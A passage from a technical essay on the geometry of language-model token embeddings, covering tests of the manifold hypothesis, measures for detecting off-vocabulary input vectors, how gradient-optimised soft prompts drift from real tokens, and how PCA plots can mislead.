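If the significance level applies to each token separately, chance would produce about as many rejections of the manifold hypothesis as the test found, except perhaps in GPT-2. Robinson and colleagues describe their smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing, which would make this comparison too harsh. But although Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, no legible token appears on both lists of rejections. Robinson and colleagues attribute such differences to training, but two random lists of these lengths would also share almost no tokens (0.04 on average).

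The smallest p-values are hard to explain by chance. Seven tokens across the four models pass the strict threshold, including " Xan" in GPT-2 and "clojure" in Llemma. The evidence for irregularities is therefore much stronger for these seven tokens than for the full lists.

As Robinson and colleagues point out, failing to reject the hypothesis at a token is uninformative. The surface there may be smooth, or the test may have missed an irregularity. A rejection is also ambiguous, because the test is valid only at radii below the surface's reach. The reach is the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. They estimated it by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the test could reject the hypothesis where the surface is smooth but sharply curved.

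They predict that prompts containing the rejected tokens will get less stable responses. They base this prediction on a theorem about generic transformers and on the geometry of the embeddings. Their experiments did not measure responses.

### How short embeddings inflate the dimension

Robinson and colleagues also argue that the embeddings can't form a manifold because the estimated dimension varies so much between tokens. In GPT-2, the small-radius estimates have a median of 389, and the middle half of them range from 20 to 531. In Llemma, the median is 4,096 at small radii and 11 at larger ones. Each Llemma embedding has 4,096 coordinates, so the small-radius median looks more like the procedure's upper limit than a measurement.

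Quemy traced much of this variation to a group of unusually short embeddings near the origin, which act as a hub. Like the glitch tokens near GPT-J's centroid, they are closer to an ordinary token than most other ordinary tokens are, and they are all at about the same distance from it. As a ball around an ordinary token grows, it takes in the whole hub almost at once, so the number of tokens inside it jumps and the method produces a very high dimension estimate.

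When Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, the median small-radius dimension was 507. At that dimension, widening the ball around a token by 1% multiplies the number of tokens inside by about 155. Removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings cut the median to 41, at which the same widening multiplies the number by about 1.5. The share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. At larger radii the median changed much less, rising from 46 to 57.

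The number of formal rejections hardly changed, falling from three tokens to two. Three rejections in 4,000 is also about what a threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance.

Other models show the same effect. Earlier work found that the dimension of Pythia's embeddings rose from 27 in the 160-million-parameter version to 122 in the 12-billion-parameter version. Quemy reproduced these figures, but the estimates were only 10 to 17 without the shortest tenth of the embeddings. Removing a random tenth instead raised the estimates slightly in the Pythia models Quemy tested this way, so having fewer tokens doesn't explain the fall.

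The explanation fits GPT-2 less well than Pythia. None of GPT-2's embeddings is shorter than half the median length, and the shortest mostly belong to frequent tokens. When a vocabulary's embeddings are not centred on the origin, the tokens nearest the centroid can play the same role as short embeddings, because distances between tokens depend only on their relative positions.

After the trim, separate regions of each vocabulary had dimensions within about 10% of one another. This weakens the argument based on varying dimension, but each region held hundreds of tokens, so differences between individual tokens could average out. The remaining numbers are also rough, because in Quemy's calibration on artificial data, the estimator returned 14 for a true dimension of 15 but only 45 for a true dimension of 80.

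### A lower-dimensional manifold after all?

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that token embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. They ran PCA on each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and defined the token's intrinsic dimension as the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance.

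In GPT-2 Medium, whose embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, the listed examples have values from 508 for "56" to 635 for the fragment "oit". Tokens with low values tended to have neighbours with related meanings. The neighbours of "56" were other numbers, and those of "Nissan" (599) were other car makers.

These values are low compared with 1,024, but Lee and colleagues' method also returned 611 for a random Gaussian cloud, which has no lower-dimensional surface. A value near 600 is therefore not evidence of such a surface. The value for "56" is clearly below this baseline, which suggests that number tokens vary in fewer directions than random points do. Lee and colleagues say that the absolute values depend on the settings and that the comparison between tokens matters more.

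They also approximated each embedding by a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights adding up to 1. The weights were similar in different models of the same family, so the models arrange neighbouring tokens in similar ways. But this comparison doesn't measure how accurately the sums reproduce the embeddings, so it doesn't establish that the tokens lie on nearly flat patches.

The two papers conflict less than their wording suggests. Robinson and colleagues test for a surface that is smooth at every token, so a few exceptions are enough to reject it. Lee and colleagues use "manifold" for an approximate description whose dimension varies from token to token, which Robinson and colleagues would not count as a single manifold. Dey and colleagues proposed a stratified manifold, which would allow both varying dimensions and a few irregular points. The two methods also work at different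 scales. Robinson and colleagues' test can detect a bend among a token's closest neighbours, while Lee and colleagues' method averages over 1,200 neighbours.

Neither result gives a rule for deciding whether a new vector is off the manifold. Robinson and colleagues' test applies to tokens already in the vocabulary, and Lee and colleagues' dimension describes a vector's neighbours but does not measure their distance from it.

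### Four working tests

A practical test measures some property of a vector $z$ and compares it with the same property of the real tokens. The distance to the nearest token is

$$\delta(z) = \min_i \|z - x_i\|$$

and the comparison is each token's distance to its own nearest neighbour. The distance from the centroid is

$$R(z) = \|z - c\|$$

PCA provides a third measure. If the vocabulary varies mostly along its first $m$ principal components, a vector far outside them is unusual. The length of the part outside is

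$$\epsilon_m(z) = \left\|(z-c) - \sum_{k=1}^{m} \big((z-c)\cdot q_k\big)\,q_k\right\|$$

With $m = 2$, this is the part of the vector that a two-dimensional plot leaves out. The Mahalanobis distance uses every component and divides each squared coordinate by the tokens' variance $\lambda_k$ in that direction:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\big((z-c)\cdot q_k\big)^2}{\lambda_k}}$$

A given displacement adds more to the Mahalanobis distance $D$ in a direction where tokens hardly vary. The average of $D^2$ over the vocabulary is exactly the dimension $d$, so a typical token in 4,096 dimensions has a distance of about 64.

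The table gives the four measures, calculated for an invented vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. The tokens form a Gaussian cloud in which 100 directions share 90% of the variance equally and the other 3,996 share the rest. A typical token lies 1.0 from the centroid.

| Vector | Nearest token | From centroid | Outside first 100 components | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical token | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 64 |
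| The centroid | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random direction, 1.0 from the centroid | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 197 |
| Along the first component only | 5.8 | 6.1 | 0 | 64 |

The centroid passes the nearest-token test, because it is closer to a token than most tokens are to one another. It fails a test that sets a minimum as well as a maximum distance from the centroid, because every token lies well away from it. GPT-J's centroid would pass the nearest-token test even more easily, because glitch tokens lie close to it.

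The random vector passes the centroid test, and it is only slightly farther than usual from the nearest token. But almost all of its length lies outside the first 100 components, three times as much as for a typical token, and its Mahalanobis distance is also three times as large.

The vector along the first component passes that test because it has nothing outside the first 100 components. Its Mahalanobis distance is exactly that of a typical token, yet it lies six times as far from the centroid as a typical token does. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of 4,096 terms, each about 1 for a typical token. For this vector, a single term accounts for the whole sum, so the vector lies 64 standard deviations from the centroid in one direction.

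The Mahalanobis distance also treats the vocabulary as one cloud. Suppose the tokens form two groups whose centres lie 0.9 from the centroid on opposite sides, and each token is 0.44 from its group's centre. Two tokens in the same group are then about 0.62 apart. The centroid passes the Mahalanobis test because its distance is 0, but it fails the nearest-token test because it lies in the gap between the groups, about 1.0 from the nearest token.

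Each test requires choosing a cutoff. A cutoff that 99% of GPT-J's tokens pass still counts about 500 real tokens as off-manifold. Under-trained tokens make the nearest-token test too easy to pass around the centroid, so it makes sense to leave them out of the comparison.

The Mahalanobis test can reject ordinary new vectors if it uses the same tokens to estimate the variances and set the cutoff. For a Gaussian vocabulary of GPT-J's size, the tokens used in the fit would have an average $D^2$ of 4,096, while new vectors from the same distribution would average about 4,460, a difference of about four standard deviations. Estimating the variances from part of the vocabulary and setting the cutoff on the rest avoids this problem.

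### Unusual inputs and unusual hidden states

All four tests use only the input vector, so they can't show whether it affects the model in an unfamiliar way. In a prompt of real tokens in random order, every vector is a token embedding, but the training text probably contained nothing like the sequence. Glitch tokens are also in the vocabulary, but the model's layers had little or no training on them.

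An input can also fail the tests with little effect on what the first layer computes. Multiplying a typical GPT-J embedding by 1.5 moves it 1.0 from its original position and leaves it 1.73 from the centroid, well outside the usual range of 0.9 to 1.1 for that distance. But layer normalisation removes the extra length, so the first layer computes almost exactly what it would have for the original token, although later layers may still be affected.

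A test for unfamiliar effects would compare the hidden states an input produces with those ordinary text produces at the same layer. The same four formulas work, with a large sample of hidden states from ordinary text in place of the vocabulary.

Hidden states can differ in geometry from embeddings, so their geometry has to be measured separately. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates. In every model, the highest estimate for any layer was about 19 to 22. Both estimators were well behaved from layer 1 onwards, but one gave inflated values at layer 0, where the vectors are still token embeddings. The paper connects the inflated values with Robinson and colleagues' rejections, although short embeddings like those Quemy identified could also cause them.

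*Less is More* (2025) found that the local dimension of hidden states varies between regions of the space, so a cutoff for deciding which inputs are off the manifold may not suit one kind of text if it was based on another.

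## Why does gradient descent leave the region of real tokens?

Gradient descent moves away from real tokens because the loss depends only on the model's output, and a vector between tokens can lower it just as well as a token can. The first step produces a vector that belongs to no token. How far the search then moves depends on the starting point, the step size and any penalty the researcher adds. In several experiments the vectors reached a low loss close to where they began, so an optimised input can differ from every token and still lie near one.

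### The loss and its gradient

Suppose the free vectors $Z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ stand before or after the embeddings $X$ of some ordinary text, and the chosen output is a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The loss adds up the model's surprise at each of them:

$$L(Z) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid Z, X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

As with a single vector, the search takes small steps against the gradient of this loss, while the weights and the embeddings of the ordinary text stay fixed.

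Optimising a prompt for a whole task means summing the loss over many examples with known answers. *EmbedGrad* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for short instructions such as "please reason step by step", starting from the instruction's own token embeddings.

The gradient shows why the vocabulary has no hold on the search. For a single target token $t$ and a final hidden state $h$, it is

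$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = J_i^\top \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j u_j - u_t \Big), \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h}{\partial z_i}$$

The bracket contains rows of the unembedding matrix $U$, and descending the gradient moves $h$ towards the target's row and away from the rows of other likely tokens. The matrix $J_i$ describes how $h$ responds to small changes in $z_i$. The input embedding matrix $E$ doesn't appear in the expression. In a tied model the rows of $U$ are also the token embeddings, but $J_i^\top$ carries them back through every layer, so the step doesn't necessarily point towards any token.

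### Starting points in GPT-J

In a strongly anisotropic model, gradient descent can easily start far from the real tokens. The table gives typical distances for several possible starting points, based on the radii mwatkins measured for GPT-J. A real token's distance from the centroid and both distances for the zero vector are measurements, and the other values are calculated from them.

| Starting point | From the centroid | From a typical token |
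|---|---|---|
| A real token | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| The mean of four random tokens | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| The zero vector | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| A random vector of length 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The random vector has the same length as a typical token, so its norm is not unusual. But it is nearly perpendicular to the centroid, so it lies $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.718^2} = 2.64$ from the centroid and about $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.99^2} = 2.82$ from a typical token. The random vector lacks the component that all of GPT-J's tokens share, and the search will add this component only if doing so lowers the loss.

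Most recent models have this problem to a lesser degree. If the centroid lies 15% of a token's length from the origin, a random vector of the same length as a token is 1.01 token lengths from the centroid, and a real token is 0.99 from it. The random vector is still about as far from its nearest tokens as unrelated tokens are from one another, but its distance from the centroid no longer distinguishes it from a real token.

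### How far a step goes

Most of these searches use Adam. Because of its scaling, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate $\eta$ on the first step, however small that gradient is. In $d$ dimensions the whole vector therefore moves

$$\sqrt{d\,\eta^2} = \eta\sqrt{d}$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and GPT-J's 4,096 coordinates, each step has length 0.064. Two typical tokens are 1.42 apart, so about 22 steps in the same direction cover the distance between them. If the steps went in independent random directions, the distance from the starting point would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, and covering 1.42 would take about 490 steps. A real search falls between these two cases, since successive gradients point partly in the same direction.

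A learning rate alone is a poor guide to whether a search stays near its starting point, because the same rate can cover a different fraction of the distance between tokens in another model. Rumbelow and Watkins report in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that the average token lies 3.39 from the centroid in the smallest GPT-2, compared with 1.003 in GPT-J. The small GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, so a step with $\eta = 0.001$ has a length of 0.028, while typical tokens are roughly 4.8 apart. Crossing that gap takes about 170 aligned steps, nearly eight times as many as in GPT-J.

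Layer normalisation adds a slow outward drift. If the model rescales its input before doing anything else with it, the loss is nearly the same for $z$ and for any positive multiple of $z$. The gradient $g$ is then nearly perpendicular to $z$, and a plain gradient step gives

$$\|z - \eta g\|^2 \approx \|z\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2$$

The vector tends to get longer with each step, because the step is at a right angle to it and the loss does not favour shorter vectors. With steps of length 0.064, a vector of length 2 would grow to about 2.05 after 50 steps and 2.46 after 500. No GPT-J token is longer than 2.24. Adam's rescaling can change the angle, and weight decay counteracts the growth.

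### A low loss close to the start

The vectors often don't need to go far. One informal experiment used ModernBERT-large, a model from December 2024 that fills in missing words. The starting sentence was "The animal that says bark is a" followed by a blank, which the model naturally fills with "dog". The target was the model's probabilities for the same sentence with "neigh" in place of "bark". All the ordinary tokens in the sentence became free vectors.

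The loss fell quickly towards zero. After 500 steps, the vector for " bark" had moved 0.8, while " bark" and " neigh" are about 2.5 apart. Its nearest token by both distance and angle was still " bark", both then and after 10,000 steps.

The vector had moved more towards " neigh" than towards any other token, but the cosine between its path and the direction of " neigh" was only about 0.3. That is far above the 0.03 typical of a random direction in a space of about a thousand dimensions, but most of the movement was still perpendicular to the direction of " neigh". The vector ended about $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 0.8^2 - 2(2.5)(0.8)(0.3)} = 2.39$ from " neigh", compared with 2.5 at the start. The other words' vectors changed too, so the experiment doesn't show that this small move would have been enough by itself.

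The high dimension of the input space helps to explain the short distances. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the gradient, so a small step along the gradient changes the loss about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a typical random step of the same length. In GPT-J, this factor is 64. A model can therefore be very sensitive to an optimised change even when random noise of the same size has little effect.

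There are also many solutions. The output probabilities depend on a final hidden state with $d$ coordinates, so matching them exactly imposes at most $d$ conditions, while ten free vectors have $10d$ adjustable numbers. If the conditions are independent, any exact solution belongs to a family of solutions with at least $9d$ dimensions. The experimenter similarly proposed that low-loss solutions form a vast connected set that passes close to every starting point.

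To test this, the experimenter replaced the token embeddings with random vectors drawn from an ellipsoid fitted to the vocabulary. The loss again approached zero, and no vector moved enough to change its nearest token. A repeat with Llama-3.2-1B used 64 random sequences. The average KL divergence from the target probabilities, which is zero for identical distributions, fell below 0.01 in fewer than 1,000 steps. Nearly all coordinates moved by less than 0.02. Even if all 2,048 coordinates of a vector had moved that much, the vector would have travelled a distance of only 0.9, while two typical tokens of this model are about 1.3 apart.

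Yet in Llama the nearest tokens did change, to other tokens equally unrelated to the task. The experimenter found this puzzling, but the random starting points could explain it. A vector that starts exactly on a token must move at least half the distance to another token before that one can be nearer. A random vector starts at almost the same distance from thousands of tokens, so a slight move can change which of them is nearest. ModernBERT's random vectors may have had a clearer nearest token, for instance one near the centroid. When a vector starts at random, a change in its nearest token is therefore poor evidence that it moved far or changed meaning.

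### Solutions near any word

In *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024) limited the distance directly in a much larger experiment. They tested three systems that take text and process images: the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, the object detector OWL-v2 and an image classifier. From eight example images, they optimised the embedding of one new word so that the system would generate, detect or classify a particular thing, such as one black Labrador.

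They started each search at an anchor, the embedding of an existing word, and kept the new embedding inside a ball around it. If $a$ is the anchor and $\rho$ is the distance from $a$ to the nearest other word, the rule is

$$\|v - a\| \le \delta\rho$$

Trabucco and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which moves $v$ back to the nearest point on the ball's surface whenever a gradient step carries it outside. They optimised 4,800 embeddings, covering 40 concepts, ten anchors per dataset and four values of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 1.

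Performance stopped improving at $\delta = 0.5$, where it was indistinguishable from that of unconstrained searches. At that limit, the distance from $v$ to the anchor is at most half the distance from the anchor to its nearest neighbour, so no other word can be closer to $v$. Performance did not depend on whether the anchor was related to the concept. For example, one embedding whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a red vase.

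These embeddings pass the nearest-token test for being on the manifold, since they are closer to a word than words usually are to one another. But the test doesn't detect how optimisation has changed their effect on the model. Trabucco and colleagues liken the optimised embeddings to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They also truncated Stable Diffusion's text encoder after a given number of layers. With only the early layers, an embedding optimised for a sombrero but anchored at "strawberry" still produced a strawberry. The sombrero appeared only when the final layers were included.

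The solutions also depended on the model. Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map between two models' embedding spaces, using more than 40,000 shared words, and used it to transfer the optimised embeddings. The tightly constrained ones generally stopped working. Without the constraint, some transferred much better, and embeddings of common objects learned for classification reached up to 84% of the normal performance in image generation.

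The study covers many concepts and starting words, so near-token solutions are clearly common in these text encoders. It is weaker evidence about chat models. Many different images would count as a recognisable vase, but forcing a model to produce a long exact sentence is a stricter demand and could require larger changes to the input.

### Does EmbedGrad stay near its starting tokens?

Hou and colleagues provide evidence from language models, but their measure of closeness is hard to interpret. The optimised instruction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 500 mathematics problems from 14.74% to 58.96%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 56.18% to 65.34%. Part of the smaller model's gain came from reduced repetition. Before optimisation, more than two thirds of its failed answers repeated their last phrase until they reached the length limit, and afterwards this nearly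 disappeared.

To see whether the instruction had kept its wording, Hou and colleagues compared each optimised vector $v$ with every token, using a softmax over inner products:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{v \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{v \cdot x_k}}$$

In every case the starting token ranked first, with a score above 0.95. They concluded that the optimisation stays within a small neighbourhood of the original meaning.

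However, inner products don't measure distance. Doubling $v$ doubles all its inner products and so raises the leading token's score, even though it moves the vector a long way. The reported scores are also surprisingly high. In a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a score of 0.95 requires the leading inner product to exceed a typical one by about 15. A token's inner product with itself is its squared length, which is about 1.7 for a typical token of Qwen3-32B. If the embeddings of the Qwen2.5 models are of similar length, even an unchanged token would score far below 0.95. Either the optimised vectors had become much longer or the actual calculation differed from the published formula.

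Hou and colleagues' result supports the claim that the starting token remained the best match by inner product, but not that the vectors stayed close to it. They used a learning rate of 0.01 for models of about 1.5 billion parameters. With Adam and 1,536 coordinates, one early step at that rate would have a length of 0.39, so a few steps could move a vector as far as another token.

### How the starting point shapes the result

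If good solutions exist near almost any point, where an optimised vector ends up will depend largely on where it started. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) optimised vectors from two very different starting points. Each "steering token" is a single input vector that stands for an instruction, such as answering in French or using 50 to 70 words. They trained each vector so that a frozen model, when given a question, would produce the same output probabilities with the vector as with the written instruction.

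Each vector started at the mean of the embeddings of the instruction's tokens. After training, the nearest token to each language vector was the name of that language, with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52 in Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B. The length vectors were nearest to digit tokens that matched the limits, such as "50" and "70".

The starting point alone could produce cosines of this size. The mean of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each of them. If "Answer in French." is four tokens, a vector that starts at their mean has a cosine of about 0.5 with each one, including "French". Training may have preserved the component for "French" better than the others, since "French" was the nearest token at the end, but the similarity is not evidence that the search found the right word.

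A further vector, written `<and>`, serves to combine two instructions. Radevski and colleagues started it at zero and added a penalty that keeps its direction away from those of the instruction vectors:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{b} \cos(e_{\text{and}}, e_b)^2$$

The sum runs over the 11 instruction vectors $e_b$ used in this stage of training, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. The penalty is smallest when $e_{\text{and}}$ is perpendicular to all of them.

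The tokens nearest to the trained `<and>` vector had cosines of only 0.09 to 0.10 with it. Radevski and colleagues describe this as close to random and place the vector in a distinct region of the embedding space. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.07 with its nearest match among 130,000 to 150,000 tokens, so the trained vector is only slightly closer to a token than chance would predict. The language vectors are much closer to tokens.

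Starting at zero probably contributed more to the separation from real tokens than the penalty did. Being perpendicular to 11 vectors removes only 11 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the penalty does not apply to the rest of the vocabulary. A vector that starts at zero has no component from any token, and the gradient determines its direction from the first step. Radevski and colleagues varied both choices in Qwen3-4B but reported the variants' performance, not their position, so the separate effects on position remain uncertain.

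The performance figures show that the vector's starting point can matter even when results on the training task don't show a difference. The table gives the percentage of answers that satisfied two instructions at once. "Familiar" pairs were used to train the `<and>` vector, and "new" pairs included at least one instruction that wasn't used in that training.

| Starting point of `<and>` | Familiar pairs, no penalty | New pairs, no penalty | New pairs, with penalty |
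|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 94.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 |
| Embedding of the word "and" | 94.2 | 55.2 | 70.8 |
| Average of the instruction vectors | 94.3 | 58.4 | 64.4 |

The three starts did equally well on familiar pairs, but on new pairs, without the penalty, they were up to 12 points apart. Trabucco and colleagues concluded that initialisation hardly matters, but they tested each embedding on the concept it was optimised for, which corresponds to the familiar pairs. The search can reach a low loss from many starting points, and the solutions can still behave differently in situations the loss didn't cover.

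Differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance. When Radevski and colleagues varied the penalty's weight for the zero start, accuracy on new pairs changed irregularly: it was 67.6 with no penalty, and 65.0, 69.1 and 63.9 at weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The 15.6 points that the penalty added for the "and" start are less likely to be due to chance.

### Penalties that pull vectors back to tokens

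A researcher who wants readable text has to make the objective account for the vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins faced this problem in the prompt search that led them to the glitch tokens. They borrowed the idea for the search from work on image classifiers, where researchers adjust an image's pixels until the classifier is as confident as possible that it shows, say, a goldfish. Pixel values can change gradually, but a prompt has to consist of whole tokens, so they did not want solutions that lay between tokens.

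Rumbelow described their method in comments on the forum where they published it. They started from the means of token clusters or from points close to the target output, held every vector at length 1, and penalised its distance from the nearest real token. With a weight $\lambda$ for the penalty, an objective of this kind is

$$L_{\text{total}}(Z) = L(Z) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_j \|z_i - x_j\|$$

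The search could target several tokens by maximising their average probability, but Rumbelow noted that good solutions then took much longer to find.

Fixing a vector's length at 1 does not by itself keep it near the tokens. If every GPT-J token is also scaled to length 1, the tokens lie about 0.50 from their centroid, while a random vector of length 1 lies 1.32 from it. The proportions are the same as for the original embeddings, because scaling leaves angles unchanged. The vector has to get the tokens' shared direction from the starting point and the distance penalty.

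The penalty can trap a vector at a poor token, because it rises in every direction away from each token. If the output loss is less steep than $\lambda$ in every direction around a token, a vector that lands there stays, even if a much better token lies elsewhere. A straight line between two typical GPT-J tokens passes through a midpoint 0.71 from both. The penalty has risen by $0.71\lambda$ at that point, so the total loss is lower than at the start only if the output loss has fallen by more than that. This requires the probability of the target to double by the midpoint with $\lambda = 1$, and to rise about 1,200-fold with $\lambda = 10$.

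A smaller weight on the distance penalty lets the vectors move more freely but may leave them between tokens. Squaring the distance can also leave them away from tokens, because the gradient of a squared penalty is zero at the token itself. If the output loss has slope $g$ there, the vector stops about $g/2\lambda$ from the token, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. A common compromise in constrained optimisation is to start with a small weight and increase it, so that the search can explore before it settles.

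In a model like GPT-J, the penalty would also pull many vectors towards glitch tokens such as " attRot", which tend to be the closest tokens to vectors that resemble no particular token. Cluster means, which Rumbelow and Watkins used as one of their starting points, are especially likely to be pulled this way. Excluding under-trained tokens from the search for the nearest token avoids the problem.

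Rumbelow reported that fixing the length improved the search, and suggested that another project had probably failed to get meaningful results because it didn't penalise distance. Rumbelow didn't provide a controlled comparison for either claim. The experiments by Trabucco and colleagues also show that such a penalty has limits, since an embedding well inside the neighbourhood of "cat" can act as a vase. Keeping a vector near a token reduces the distance it moves when someone replaces it with that token, but even a small move can remove the change that produced the output.

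## What does a PCA of optimised inputs against the vocabulary show?

If a PCA plot shows a gap between optimised inputs and real tokens, they lie apart in the full embedding space. Inputs that appear among the tokens may also lie apart from them, because the plot leaves out nearly all of the dimensions. Whether a gap appears depends partly on which vectors the researcher fitted the PCA to. The gap may have existed before optimisation began, so a plot of only the finished inputs doesn't show what caused it.

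### Close to words, or in a region of their own?

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), an early paper on soft prompts, found that the tokens nearest to each trained prompt vector by cosine similarity formed clusters of related words. Random vectors drawn from the embedding space had no such clusters around them. The paper took this as a sign that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations.

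In the workshop paper *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) reported that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those containing natural language. They warned that comparing soft prompts directly with text may therefore mislead, and that uninterpretable prompts could leave deployed models open to malicious manipulation. The paper's abstract doesn't give the models, tasks, number of prompts, projection method or distances, so it doesn't establish how large the separation was or how many models have it. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, cite the finding to support the view that a soft prompt's nearest tokens are a poor guide to its content.

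The two findings are compatible, because every vector has a nearest token, however far away that token is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, found both patterns in the same vectors. They trained soft prompts for six models and compared each trained vector with the token it had started from. In every model, the starting token was still the nearest token for 84 to 100% of the vectors. But in five of the six, the median cosine between a vector and its starting token was only 0.25 to 0.34.

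In a simplified case, such a vector can move more than twice the distance between two tokens and still be nearest to the token it started from. Suppose all tokens have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so any two are 1.41 apart, and training leaves the vector's component along its starting token unchanged. If the vector's cosine with its starting token is then 0.3, it has gained a perpendicular part of length 3.18. This puts it 3.18 from its starting token and about 3.48 from every other token.

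The sixth model, a version of GPT-OSS-20B, looks like an exception, with a median cosine of 0.999. The scale of its embeddings may explain this. A cosine of 0.999 corresponds to a sideways movement of 4.5% of the starting length. If the model's typical token length is about 98, as Shravan's figures imply for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, its vectors moved about 4.4 units. The same movement in a model whose tokens have lengths of 1.0 to 1.3 would give a cosine of 0.22 to 0.28, much like the values in the other five models.

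### Fitting PCA to the vocabulary alone

When a researcher fits PCA to the vocabulary and then adds the optimised inputs to the plot, the inputs do not affect the axes. The inputs may differ from tokens mainly in directions these axes leave out.

Take a random vector of length 2 in GPT-J's embedding space, which lies 2.64 from the centroid. As an idealisation, assume that its direction from the centroid is unrelated to the principal components. Its coordinate on each component then has a typical size of

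$$\frac{2.64}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 0.04$$

How central 0.04 looks depends on how widely the tokens spread along the plotted axes. The invented vocabulary used earlier to compare tests for off-manifold inputs has most of its variance shared among 100 directions, and its tokens have a standard deviation of 0.095 on each leading axis. The vector therefore appears less than half a standard deviation from the middle on each axis, well inside the cloud of tokens, although in the full embedding space it is 2.6 times as far from the centroid as a typical token.

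If the vocabulary were spread equally in every direction, the tokens would have a standard deviation of only 0.016 on each axis, and the same vector would appear near the edge of the cloud. Distant inputs are therefore hardest to see in a vocabulary-only plot when the vocabulary is much wider in a few directions than in the rest.

GPT-J's glitch tokens also appear in the middle of such a plot. Rumbelow and Watkins published a list of the 50 tokens closest to the centroid, with distances from 0.06 to 0.145. The list includes the Japanese tokens " サーティ" and " サーティワン", at 0.105 and 0.144. A projection can't place a token farther from the middle than its full distance from the centroid, so all 50 must appear within 0.145 of the middle. The random vector can appear among them even though it lies about 2.6 from each one, so a reader might wrongly conclude that it resembles an unused or non-Latin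 token.

The idealisation fails if a leading component points partly along the centroid's direction. If the first axis had a cosine of 0.3 with that direction, random vectors would be shifted by about 0.52 along the axis relative to the tokens, because they lack the tokens' shared component. That shift is more than five standard deviations in the invented vocabulary, so the gap would be visible even if PCA were fitted only to tokens.

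### Fitting PCA to both sets

If the researcher fits PCA to the tokens and inputs together, the inputs can create an axis of their own. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the vectors has a mean at distance $\delta$ from the mean of the others. The difference between the two groups adds variance

$$f(1-f)\,\delta^2$$

along the line joining the means. The table applies this formula to an idealised round vocabulary with GPT-J's dimensions and radii, where each direction holds a variance of about 0.00025.

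| Vectors added to 50,257 tokens | Variance added along their main direction | Compared with an average direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, all offset by 2.64 in the same direction | 0.014 | 56 times |
| 100 random vectors of length 2 | 0.006 | 24 times |
| 100 inputs, each offset by 2.64 in its own random direction | 0.00014 | 0.6 times |
| One input offset by 2.64 | 0.00014 | 0.6 times |

The 100 inputs with a common offset make up only 0.2% of the vectors, but they determine the first principal component and appear as a separate cluster about 2.6 from the tokens. The same number of equally distant inputs with no common direction have little effect on the axes. A joint plot therefore shows a shared displacement much better than it shows distance alone.

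The random vectors form a cluster, although they haven't been optimised, because they all lack the tokens' shared component. This gives them a common offset of 1.718. Random starting points alone could therefore explain a similar cluster of optimised inputs in GPT-J.

The plot also depends on the number of inputs. If the vocabulary's two leading components each held 5% of its variance, it would take about 370 inputs with the full common offset, rather than 100, to displace either one from a two-dimensional plot. Two researchers with the same model and the same kind of input could therefore get different plots because one included more inputs.

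The prompts trained by Zhang and colleagues fall between the table's two extremes. The movements of the 256 vectors in each prompt had an effective rank (a measure of how many directions they used) of 44 to 157. This was lower than in shuffled or Gaussian controls, so the vectors moved partly in common directions. As a rough illustration, suppose 256 vectors each moved 3.18 token lengths, with the squared movement shared equally among 44 directions. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens with 4,096 coordinates, these movements would add only about 1.6 times the average variance to each of those directions. Real vocabularies vary much more in some directions than in others, and a few such high-variance directions would be enough to keep these movements off the plot.

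### Fitting PCA to the inputs alone

Fitting PCA to only a handful of inputs can make ordinary vectors look exceptional. If we fit PCA to 20 random tokens from the idealised round vocabulary and then project the remaining tokens onto the same axes, the 20 have a standard deviation of about 0.22 on each axis, compared with 0.016 for the rest. The rest therefore appear as a small, dense core, with the 20 scattered about 14 times as widely around it. The 20 really are far from the other tokens, but they are not unusual, because any two tokens in this vocabulary are far apart.

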